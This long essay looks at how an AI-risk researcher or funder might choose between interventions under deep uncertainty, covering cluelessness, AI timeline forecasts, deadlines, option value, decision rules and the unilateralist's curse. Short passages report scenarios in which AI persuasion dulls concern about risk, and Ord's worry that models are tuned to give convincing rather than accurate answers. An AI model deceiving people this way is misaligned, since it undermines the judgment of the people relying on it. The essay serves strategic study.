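In August 2026, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited responses to DiGiovanni's argument. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that week in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He grants that it can be extremely difficult to tell what would be best, but he thinks this difficulty is far from enough to establish cluelessness, which he takes to imply that nobody could reach a reasonable judgment however carefully they investigated. He is more confident that starting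 a nuclear war would be bad in prospect than that all three premises are true.

Chappell also says that lacking a method for finding the right probability doesn't show that there isn't one. He proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run, with exceptions.

One commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges nuclear war to be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment over his. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this or any other philosophical question, including whether the past is a guide to the future. In his view, people have to judge the claims for themselves.

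That may be enough to reject nuclear war, but it helps the researcher less. Evaluations and campaigns both have good visible effects, so Chappell's principle favors either one over doing harm but doesn't rank them. To choose between two options that look about equally good now, the researcher would need a much stronger correlation between visible and long-run value.

It might seem that she can ignore the whole dispute, because if she is clueless then nothing she does can be a mistake on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni disagrees, since other values could still guide her. He adds that people who reject his argument should ask which part they reject:

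- Someone who thinks it is fine to set aside the consequences she is clueless about should arguably work on near-term causes.
- Someone who believes in best guesses about everything should try to account for strange, speculative considerations too.
- Someone who thinks that a few cautious options, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, escape the problem should choose those over more popular interventions.

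### Why gathering evidence isn't a general solution

Thorstad and Mogensen begin with the view that effects on the long-term future make up the vast majority of most options' expected value. If people are usually clueless about those effects, they are clueless about the value of nearly everything they might do. It is then unclear whether and how a rational person could act in typical choices, which Thorstad and Mogensen call the problem of decision paralysis. They also describe a separate problem of demandingness, which is that modeling the long-term effects of even a small choice, such as getting up early, would take several years.

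Thorstad and Mogensen argue that gathering evidence before acting can't solve either problem in general, though they don't object to it in particular cases. It makes every decision more demanding. Gathering evidence is also an action, and its long-term effects are as unknown as those of most other actions. If the researcher can't act until she knows the long-term effects of acting, she can't begin her inquiry either.

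They also reject several ways of calculating an answer. If someone assigns precise probabilities, her choice may depend on whether getting up early prevents a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁴, and no human can judge such differences. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities needs a threshold, and she can't tell whether these probabilities fall above or below it.

Representing uncertainty with a set of probabilities creates other difficulties. If someone may take any action that is best according to at least one probability in the set, almost everything is permissible, including skipping work to poison pigeons. Requiring an action to be best according to all of them rules out almost everything. If she considers only the best and worst cases, she would compare flourishing across the galaxy with astronomical suffering and ignore everything in between.

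### From what to do to how to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen think the way out is to ask a different question. *Substantive* rationality concerns which option to choose, while *procedural* rationality concerns how to go about choosing. The two can come apart. If Frank buys the stock with the highest expected value because mysterious voices told him to, he has chosen the right option by an irrational process. So even when nobody can say which option is best, it may be clear how a sensible person would decide. They give three cases:

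- With a billion dollars to donate, you should gather substantial evidence and compare many options. You should build detailed models of the long-term consequences of projects that aim to affect the distant future, and compare them with alternatives such as global health.
- With five hundred dollars, you should if possible hand the decision to an organization with more resources for making it. Otherwise you should compare a few options with sparse models and a little evidence.
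- When deciding whether to get out of bed, you should gather no evidence and choose quickly, considering only the short-term consequences.

Part of their explanation is the familiar trade-off between the benefit of an inquiry and the time and resources it takes, which favors more effort when the stakes are high and the effects are predictable enough.

They also argue that a simpler procedure can be more accurate, even when thinking costs nothing. Suppose you want to predict how many miles a car will last. A statistical model should include its make and design, but if you add the driver's weight, the predictions will probably get worse. The reason lies in this formula:

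expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low on average. Variance is how much its predictions would change if you fitted it to different data. Adding variables tends to reduce bias, but it also lets the model fit accidental patterns in the data, which increases variance.

Suppose a funder's simple model of a campaign leaves out everything after the first ten years, which gives it a bias of 3 units and a standard deviation of 1. Its squared error, apart from the irreducible part, is 3² + 1² = 10. A model that adds the later effects might have a bias of 1 but a standard deviation of 4, for a squared error of 17. The simple model is more accurate even though it omits effects that matter. If better data cut the detailed model's standard deviation to 2.5, its squared error would fall to 7.25 and the funder should use it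 instead.

Models of the distant future are especially prone to this problem. They need many variables and assumptions that we can't check against data, such as assumptions about how the speed of space travel will affect the future population. Statisticians normally find out whether a model is too complicated by testing its predictions on new observations, but nobody has observed the long-term effects of a campaign.

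That also makes it hard to show that the simple model is better. Thorstad and Mogensen mention a heuristic for predicting tennis matches, which is to bet on the player you recognize if you recognize only one. Researchers have checked it against real matches. DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic gives an impartial reason to act only if we have grounds to believe that it tracks the total consequences, and nobody can check that against results.

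### Careers and large grants

A choice of career falls between the small donation and the large one. If a researcher's time costs $200,000 a year, her 36 months come to $600,000, which is 1,200 times the small donation and about 1/1,700 of the large one. Thorstad and Mogensen accept that some paralysis may be appropriate in important life decisions, because someone who found such decisions easy would probably be oversimplifying. They don't say how much paralysis is appropriate.

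Their advice for the small donation partly applies here. The researcher can't hand her career to a fund, but she can ask an organization that compares interventions which of her options the field lacks, and give its answer considerable weight. If she decides for herself, the case for sparse models applies fully, because she has no data on long-term effects and every extra guess about them adds to the variance of her estimate. She could therefore compare evaluations and campaigns by what they would probably do in the next few years to help people control AI. This uses one of Bostrom's signposts and leaves out later effects.

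A funder considering a $10 million grant has more reason to build a detailed model. Thorstad and Mogensen think decision-makers with substantial resources can probably do better that way, but they present this as a judgment and give no example of it working. A larger budget means more is at stake, but it doesn't make the distant future easier to observe. It can pay for evidence about earlier steps, such as whether companies delayed releases after bad test results. The funder could model those steps in detail and treat the rest roughly, as a chess program calculates a dozen moves and then estimates the position.

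## Deadlines, and questions that can be left to later researchers or AI systems

The researcher choosing between evaluations and a campaign knew that she had 36 months. In reality, nobody knows how long people will be able to influence how AI turns out. Suppose her opportunity to influence it has the same risk of ending every month and will last *m* more months on average. The probability that she still has it after *d* months is exp(−*d*/*m*), and if she does, she can again expect *m* more months. A delay of *d* months therefore multiplies the expected value of her work by exp(−*d*/*m*).

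An inquiry that is 80% accurate raises her expected yield from 10 units a month to 13.4. It is worth doing if 13.4 × exp(−*d*/*m*) is more than 10, so *d* must be less than *m* × ln 1.34, or about 0.29*m*. The table shows, for each level of accuracy, the longest an inquiry can take and still be worth doing.

| Average time left | 60% accurate | 80% accurate | Perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 0.9 months | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
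| 36 months | 2.8 months | 10.5 months | 16.9 months |
| 120 months | 9.2 months | 35 months | 56 months |

If the deadline is uncertain but on average 36 months away, the 80% accurate inquiry can take up to 10.5 months. This is slightly longer than the 9.1 months for a known deadline, because if her chance ends partway through a delay, she loses only the months before it ended. But a 10.5-month inquiry has a 25% chance of finishing too late to be useful.

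A shorter inquiry is safer. One that takes three months and is 80% accurate raises her expected total by 31% if she has 120 months on average, 23% if she has 36, and only 4% if she has 12.

A constant risk also means that the average time left never shrinks. When she finishes one inquiry, she can do the same calculation for another, and the time she has already spent doesn't reduce how long she can justify spending on the next. But the second inquiry has less to add. Going from 80% accuracy to certainty would raise her yield from 13.4 to 16, which justifies at most 6.4 more months when *m* is 36.

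### How long forecasters think is left

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, collects forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The forecasters include Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI. The table adds a June 2026 survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute.

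| Forecaster | What the AI can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (early 2025) | Match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Patel | Learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord | Take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
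| Erdil | Do all remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The dates differ partly because they are for different milestones. For example, an AI system might be able to do most remote jobs without being able to take over the world. The date in the last row also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The institute's median expert gave that an 80% chance, which suggests only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

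There is also a wide range around each median. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will arrive by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord estimates that this forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

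A constant risk with the same median as Kokotajlo's forecast, about four years away, would give an average wait of 69 months, and the 80% accurate inquiry would be worthwhile if it took up to 20 months. With Ord's median, it could take about five years. These conversions are rough, because the forecasts rise to a peak and then decline slowly, whereas a constant risk makes the earliest date the most likely. But a three-month inquiry is worthwhile on either forecast, so the researcher doesn't need to decide between them before starting one. She would need to think harder about timelines if the inquiry took two years.

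Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick a convenient date because experts find it credible. He compares this to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear. He thinks it probably won't until transformative AI is upon us, when there will be time for only the crudest responses.

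### Preparing for an early or a late deadline

Suppose the researcher thinks she is equally likely to have an average of 12 months left or 120. If every month of work is worth the same, the longer case matters far more because it contains ten times as many months, and her 80% accurate inquiry can take up to 25 months. But if a month of work is worth ten times as much in the shorter case, the two cases matter equally at the start and the limit falls to about 7 months.

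There are good reasons to think that work does more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to prepare, society will be less ready, and the companies, governments and technology involved are easier to predict. If AI arrives late, more people will probably be working on the same problems, but today's workers will have had time to gain influence, train others and build organizations.

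Preparing for an early deadline now, and turning to later ones if there is still time, works for projects that somebody can start quickly, but not for a project that takes ten years, such as rising to a senior position in government.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

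The discount depends on the forecast, and could be much larger under Kokotajlo's. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Ord allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. That would still be a small loss if the project had 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work pointless, but that feeling wouldn't show that the decision was wrong.

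Ord recommends that the field as a whole prepare for a range of AI arrival dates while individuals specialize in particular ones. A company employee who can influence how the next model is tested should probably plan for an early deadline, and a first-year student for a later one, even if they agree on how likely each date is. Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for early arrival. He worries that professionals who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much, and may be betting on it.

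### Different deadlines for different interventions

All these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The researcher's deadline might come earlier. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date to plan around is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three ways this could happen before any AI system controls the world:

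- A company has a superhuman system that it doesn't know how to align. Its rivals are about to build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems are making so much money that it is politically impossible to slow development or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI has become so good at persuasion that governments and companies no longer take the risk seriously, or the people who worry about it have stopped thinking clearly.

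One commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can stop 19.6 units will work for the first two seconds of the fall, and a net twice as strong will work for the first four.

Kokotajlo agreed and said he had meant the point of no return for a particular group with a certain amount of influence. The commenter still doubted there would be an identifiable date, because people lose influence gradually. The commenter thought much of that influence had already been lost, with events such as the founding of OpenAI.

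The researcher therefore needs a separate deadline for each option, because an average deadline for all AI-risk work would hide the differences between them. Suppose governments will settle the terms of an agreement in four months, after which a campaign would achieve nothing, while evaluations will stay useful for years. A six-month inquiry into whether to campaign would then be useless to her, even if it were perfectly accurate, because it would be too late to act on a finding that she should campaign.

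### Ord's reasons for working sooner or later

The value of some work also depends on when it is done. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one general reason to work later, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

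He gives four reasons to do some kinds of work sooner:

- *Course setting.* If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more effort than correcting it late.
- *Self-improvement.* A person who learns a skill early has more years in which to use it. An organization similarly benefits for longer if it becomes efficient early on.
- *Growth.* Money can earn a return, and new recruits can recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
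- *Serial depth.* Some work has stages that people must complete in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Adding workers at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would have to start. He suggested that direct research in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending more of the next decade on growth and course setting and leaving more of the direct research for afterwards.

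Comparing interventions is a form of course setting, so Ord's argument supported doing more of it early. But Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and by 2026 his own median was 12 years away. That leaves less time for preparatory work to produce results. Suppose a recruiter spends six months finding a new evaluator, who then trains for a year. If the deadline is 36 months away, the field gives up 6 months of the recruiter's work and gains 18 months of the evaluator's. If the deadline is 18 months away, the field gives up the same 6 months and gains nothing.

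One reader gave two reasons to begin some direct work early even when there is plenty of time. The first is that interesting research is better at attracting people who want to do research than talk about research, which attracts people who like talking about it. The second is that a movement may break up or lose its members' interest before the planned start of direct work. Ord himself allowed for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible or bring in researchers and donors.

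### The case for leaving questions until later

The authors of *Which questions can’t we punt?* apply this reasoning to AI strategy, the study of how AI development might go and what people should do about it. To punt a question is to leave it for later. Their argument goes like this:

1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than researchers have time for.
2. At some point, help from AI and wider human interest will greatly increase the capacity for this research. The authors think it might be a hundred times greater in about five years, though they give a range of 1.5 to 15.
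3. If a hundred times as much work will go into a question later, research on it today adds very little. The exceptions are research that helps somebody before then, and research that makes the later work come sooner or go better.
4. So strategy researchers should concentrate on informing the decisions that people have to make before that increase.

The paper also assumes that AI progress will be fairly continuous, with small changes coming before large ones. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, later researchers might never get the chance to answer the questions left to them.

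They would postpone most work on how to divide up distant galaxies and on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents. They would keep working on which checks on government power might fail as AI spreads, what people should automate first, and whether AI systems could seize power even before they are superintelligent. They suggest assuming that a question about the later stages can wait unless there is a specific reason to think it can't. But they recommend a quick first attempt at many of the postponed questions, in case some of them can't wait.

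They make a partial exception for foundational questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI might become good at answering questions within existing concepts before it becomes good at inventing new concepts. Better concepts from human researchers could then keep improving the AI's work for some time.

A researcher has to choose an intervention this year, but she can reduce the number of arguments she has to consider by leaving many of the underlying questions until later. A question can wait only if its answer wouldn't change her choice, or if she couldn't answer it now anyway. The question of how the far future should be governed can probably wait, but whether inspectors could find secret AI projects can't, because a campaign for an agreement might depend on the answer.

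### How much to discount a question that can wait

In the comments, one reader accepted the argument for cases where we can be certain which questions will get a hundred times as much work before we need the answers, but thought we usually can't be certain. The extra capacity might belong to a company that doesn't use it for strategy. AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy. Or people might need the answer earlier than expected, perhaps because persuading others takes years.

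Suppose *p* is the probability that a hundred times as much work will arrive in time, and that otherwise there will be no appreciable extra work. The value of work done now, as a share of what it would be without any later help, is then:

(1 − *p*) + *p* × 0.01

A 50% chance of later help roughly halves the value of working on a question now, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a tenth. But the best project on one question is often more than twice as good as the best project on another, so even a 50% chance needn't change which one somebody should choose. The reader concluded that people should consider the chance of later help when choosing a question, but shouldn't rule a question out on that basis alone.

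The reader also considered how a field should divide its effort, assuming that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value. Under that assumption, a question with a 50% chance of being superseded should get half as much work as an equally important one that can't be postponed, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. That is more work than the small first attempt the authors had in mind.

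One author agreed with the arithmetic but objected that work done now on a question that can wait matters mainly if the later help doesn't come, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve in that case. The answer could matter more than *p*. If such work would do three times as much good without later help as the simple estimate assumes, then even with *p* at 50% it is worth about 1.5 times that estimate. If it would do only a third as much, it is worth about 0.17 times that estimate. The author didn't know which was more likely, and also objected that people might do more good by making the later help more likely to arrive.

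The second objection was that *p* could exceed 90% for some questions. Before the industrial revolution, for example, people could reasonably have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the moon. The reader still thought that few questions would exceed 90%.

The two largely agree about what to do with questions at either extreme. They disagree about those in between, and about whether to assume by default that AI will help in time. That depends on how good AI systems become at strategy, and how soon.

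### Whether AI will be good enough at strategy in time

OpenAI and Anthropic report fast progress in automating their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people supervised the work.

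An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less encouraging. They gave AI agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and companies have released stronger models since. But the failure is relevant here because good engineering wasn't enough to produce research the specialists accepted.

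Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a similar disappointment. Its alignment team built software to automate some of their research, hoping to work faster. The software didn't speed them up, but it did help them collect examples of how automated alignment research goes wrong.

Research on AI systems at least allows for experiments, which can show whether a program runs or a model's score improves. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that AI's recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding because answers to those problems can be checked automatically during training. There is no such check on whether a treaty would reduce the risk from AI. He also said that current systems hadn't shown the strategic abilities that research needs, such as deciding which experiments to run or spotting the important conceptual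 problems.

Ord also worried that AI companies optimize their models to produce answers that users find convincing. He expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, and others that only a specialist would notice. If models are mainly learning to avoid errors that people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. A hundredfold increase in such strategy research could give people much more to read without helping them decide what to do.

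Businesses face some of the same problems. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue on business strategy, says that language models may help people make good strategic decisions but that clear methods for using them this way are lacking. A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* who had experience with scenario planning doubted that AI could provide it on demand. The main benefit often comes from the relevant people thinking about the future together, and they don't get that benefit from reading an AI-written report.

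Despite this evidence, AI may no longer be poor at strategy in two years. The share of work that Anthropic credits to Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But it would be rash to put the chance of timely help above 90% on a question whose answer nobody can check.

The researcher can work out how soon an AI system's help would have to come. If she has a known deadline of 36 months and spends the first three on an inquiry that is 80% accurate, she can expect 442 units. If she instead starts evaluations today and lets an AI system do the same inquiry later, without interrupting her work, she can expect 10 units a month until it finishes and 13.4 a month afterwards. The two plans produce the same expected total if the AI system finishes just under 12 months from now.

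If she were certain to have the AI system in six months, she should leave the question to it, since that plan would yield 462 units. But if there were a 50% chance that the system came in six months and a 50% chance that it never came, the same plan would have an expected yield of 411 units, and she should do the inquiry herself. She could test how likely the system is to arrive in time by giving a current one a comparison she has already made carefully and checking what it misses.

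### Preparations that take years

More thinking can't speed everything up. One reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* pointed out that strategy research is almost purely intellectual, while other preparations have built-in delays. The reader's example was systems for detecting and defending against biological threats, which take time to build even if somebody has already worked out the ideal design. Building a coalition takes time too, because its members have to learn to trust one another.

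Ord also says in the interview with Wiblin that running a large company requires knowledge of crises that come perhaps once a decade. Copies of an AI system might pool what each of them learns, but no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. He thinks the gap between superintelligence and competence in a senior job could be anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

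Thought and preparation can depend on each other, as they did in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they had destroyed some of their bombers. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. An AI system might think of a similar way to verify limits on AI chips. But in Ord's account, the idea also depended on both governments being ready to destroy weapons they had already built, and that readiness took time to develop.

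When a preparation takes time to build, the time available for deliberation is the time left before the deadline minus the lead time. Suppose a biological monitoring network takes 24 months to build and the deadline is 36 months away. A funder who wants any benefit from it has to decide within 12 months. A three-month inquiry would use up 8% of the total time, but a quarter of the 12 months in which the network could be useful. Pacing AI development, as some have proposed, would allow more time for both the inquiry and the building.

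If the deadline is uncertain, lead time reduces the expected value of the whole project, because the deadline may arrive before the project is ready. If the risk of the deadline arriving is constant over time and the average time left is 36 months, a project that takes 24 months to build has a 51% chance of being ready in time. That chance is 14% if the average is 12 months and 82% if it is 120 months.

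A funder can often do the slow part of a project before settling every question about how to use the results. If she is funding a network to monitor pathogens, she could start negotiating for laboratory space and hiring engineers this year, and choose which pathogens to monitor when the network is nearly ready. By then she will have better evidence about the threats, and perhaps an AI system that can help her weigh it.

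## Never acting compared with choosing badly

A funder who spends more than 12 months considering whether to build the monitoring network has in effect decided against it, because nobody could then finish it before the deadline. If the network would have helped, that is a mistake. The opposite mistake is building a network that does harm, for instance by publishing data that helps somebody design a worse pathogen.

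Doing nothing has effects too, though people often treat it as neutral and see only harmful acts as real mistakes. While a researcher hesitates, a company may release a model that nobody outside it has tested, and she can't recover the lost months.

Acting isn't always better than doing nothing. In the earlier examples, neither of her options could do harm, so the worst result was wasted time. But a campaign that pushes AI development into secrecy could leave the world worse off than if she had done nothing.

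### How confident she needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that an action helps, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does harm. Its expected value compared with doing nothing is *p*G − (1 − *p*)L. Acting is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

*p* > L / (G + L)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, she needs more than a 50% chance of being right. If the loss is four times the gain, she needs more than 80%.

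Suppose the researcher is considering a new campaign that will either do 10 units of good a month or backfire and do 40 units of harm a month. She has 36 months. If nobody can stop the harm once it starts, G is 360 and L is 1,440, so the threshold is 1,440 / 1,800 = 0.8. If she would discover the mistake after six months and could end the harm at once, L is only 240, and the threshold falls to 240 / 600 = 0.4.

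| Months before she discovers and ends the harm | Probability of being right that she needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.73 |
| Never | 0.80 |

If she is 60% confident and would need two years to notice a mistake, she shouldn't act. Another month of deliberation might raise her confidence to 70%, which still wouldn't be enough. If she instead spent that month finding a way to notice harm within a year, 60% confidence would be enough. People who can't decide whether an intervention is good may therefore make more progress by working out how they would notice if it were doing harm.

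AI-risk work gives poor feedback, so the threshold of 0.4 is probably too low. If she has an even chance of noticing the harm after six months, and otherwise never notices it, the expected loss is 840 and the threshold is 0.7. Ending a campaign also doesn't undo all its effects. A company that shut out evaluators because of the campaign may not let them back in.

These thresholds compare the campaign with doing nothing about AI risk. A researcher who could instead run evaluations that are certain to yield 10 units a month should never choose this campaign, because it can yield at most 10.

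Some people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If the researcher counts each unit of harm she causes double, the thresholds rise from 0.8 to 0.89 and from 0.4 to 0.57. That seems reasonable for harms she can foresee. If she extended it to every unforeseeable effect, she would have to do as little as possible, since almost anything she does will eventually hurt somebody. (Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument for cluelessness would say that she can't estimate *p* in the first place.)

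### Keeping the choice open

The formula leaves out a third option, which is to decide later. Suppose the harm can't be stopped and the researcher is 85% sure that the campaign would help. That is above the threshold, and acting now has an expected value of 0.85 × 360 − 0.15 × 1,440 = 90 units. But suppose she will learn in three months whether the campaign would backfire. If she waits, she launches it only if it would help, and the expected value is 0.85 × 330 = 280.5 units.

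Waiting is valuable only because she can use what she learns. If she waited three months, learned nothing and launched the campaign anyway, she could expect 82.5 units, less than if she had started at once. Being able to use later information adds 198 units, which is the option value of keeping the choice open.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing land. If a developer can't restore a valley after building on it, the possibility of learning more about its value is a reason to hold off, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Here, the researcher would prefer acting now to waiting three months only if they were more than 98% sure that the campaign would help.

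If she could end the harm as soon as the news arrived, starting three months early would gain 30 units or lose 120, so she should start early only if she is more than 80% sure. But if she can find out only by running the campaign, she learns nothing by waiting and should compare acting with abstaining. If the trial would reveal a mistake after three months, she needs to be only 25% sure.

Delay can also be irreversible. Governments may settle the terms of an agreement while she waits, and a security engineer who waits for better evidence that thieves want a model can't get it back once they have copied it. In the example with the 85% probability, waiting three months is still better than acting now unless the chance of losing her opportunity in the meantime is more than about 68%. That limit is high, but it would be lower if the news were less conclusive.

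### What different decision rules recommend

All these calculations need probabilities, which a person may not have under deep uncertainty. Other decision rules need less information, but they give different answers.

In the table below, the researcher can launch the campaign now, spend six months preparing and then decide, or abstain. Preparing displaces other work worth 20 units, but afterward she will know whether the campaign would backfire. If time is short, starting late halves what the campaign can achieve. If she launches now and the campaign backfires, she finds out after six months and stops. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and the most she could have gotten in the same situation.

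| | Helps, no hurry (0.4) | Helps, time is short (0.3) | Backfires (0.3) | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 360 | 360 | −240 | 180 | −240 | 240 |
| Prepare, then decide | 280 | 160 | −20 | 154 | −20 | 200 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

Acting now has the highest expected value. Preparing would have the highest if the chance of backfiring were above about 37% and the probabilities of the other two situations stayed in the same ratio.

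Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best, so someone following it would abstain. They would abstain even if preparing meant risking one unit for a chance to gain a thousand.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Preparing is the best choice under this rule, because abstaining could forgo 360 units and acting now could do 240 units of avoidable harm.

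Robust satisficing looks for an option that does well enough in as many situations as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as an alternative to maximizing expected value when people's estimates are too uncertain to support that. Which option it favors here depends on how much regret the researcher can accept. At a limit of 200, preparing is acceptable in all three situations and acting now in only two. At a limit of 50, acting now is acceptable in two situations and preparing in only one. At 100, the two options tie.

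*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing as part of Robust Decision Making, a method Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. In one example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They chose 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions to represent a much larger range, and measured each policy's regret in the resulting scenarios. The combination could outperform the tax alone if people's preferences varied and the technology either had increasing returns to scale or was something people learned about by adopting it. People who disagreed about the policies could therefore see which facts their disagreement depended on. A funder comparing AI-risk interventions could also list scenarios, but would have no comparable model of how companies and governments respond.

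Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of how widely an option succeeds amounts to a probability. In the table, for example, acting and preparing are each acceptable in two of the three situations at a standard of 100. If the researcher splits "Backfires" into "backfires publicly" and "backfires in private", preparing is acceptable in three of four situations and acting still in two, so the tie is broken even though nothing about the campaign has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable. They also compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like. In this comparison, an option gets one vote for each scenario in which it does well enough.

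Maximin has a different weakness, which matters for AI policy. Its recommendation can depend on whether the researcher wants to avoid the worst outcome for the world or the worst result of her own work, so she has to say which. The table measures the difference she makes. Suppose that without her campaign the world would lose 1,000 units in the two situations where the campaign would help, and nothing where it would backfire. The worst outcome for the world is then −640 if she acts now, −840 if she prepares, and −1,000 if she abstains, so maximin now recommends acting. Expected value and regret still rank the options as before, because every option in the same column loses the same amount.

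### When any one of many people can act

So far, the researcher has decided alone, but often several people could take the same step, and it affects everyone if any of them does. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each of them acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good. This happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

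Suppose a public campaign would do 1 unit of net harm. Several organizations could launch it, and each estimates its value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. Any organization whose estimate is above zero launches the campaign.

| Organizations able to launch the campaign | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should hold back from acting on their own judgment alone. One way to do this is to take a majority vote. The five organizations would then launch the harmful campaign only 3% of the time, and would still launch a campaign worth +1 unit 97% of the time. If they can't vote, each could act only when its estimate is above about 0.8. The chance of a harmful launch would then be back to 16%, and they would still launch the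 good campaign about 98% of the time.

Giving every organization a veto would be a poor solution, because the most pessimistic one would then decide, and the five would launch the good campaign only 42% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support it. One possible reason is that people's errors often aren't independent. A vote corrects mistakes that only a few members make. When nearly everyone shares a mistake, the vote entrenches it, and a person who is right can only act alone.

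The principle matters more for the researcher's campaign than for her evaluations. A useless evaluation program would mostly waste her own time, but the campaign could damage relations between the whole field and the AI companies. Before launching it, she should find out whether others have considered such a campaign and why they declined. If ten experienced people looked into it separately and turned it down, she has good evidence that her own estimate is too optimistic. Their inaction is only weak evidence if they never considered it.

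### People who let a coin decide

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to expect too much action, but there is some evidence that individuals facing big personal decisions act too little. For *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant changing nothing. The site opened in January 2013 and collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. The most popular of the important questions was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses.

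Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. If the coin had no influence, about half would have acted in line with the toss by chance. After two months, 63% had done so overall and 56% had on important questions, so the coin apparently changed some people's decisions even on those.

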